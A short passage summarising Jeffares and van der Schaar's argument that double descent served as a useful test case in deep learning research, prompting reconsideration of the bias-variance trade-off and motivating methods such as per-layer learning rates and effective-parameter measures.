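Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that predictions about which research will be useful are uncertain but better than chance. They also accept that double descent has been useful as a test case. It led researchers to reconsider the bias-variance trade-off, and it directly motivated several methods, including rules for setting a different learning rate in each layer, a framework for measuring the gap between training and test performance, and the effective-parameter measure for neural networks. The averaging experiments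 also showed that, with a fixed computing budget, several networks slightly larger than the threshold can be a better choice than one very large network.
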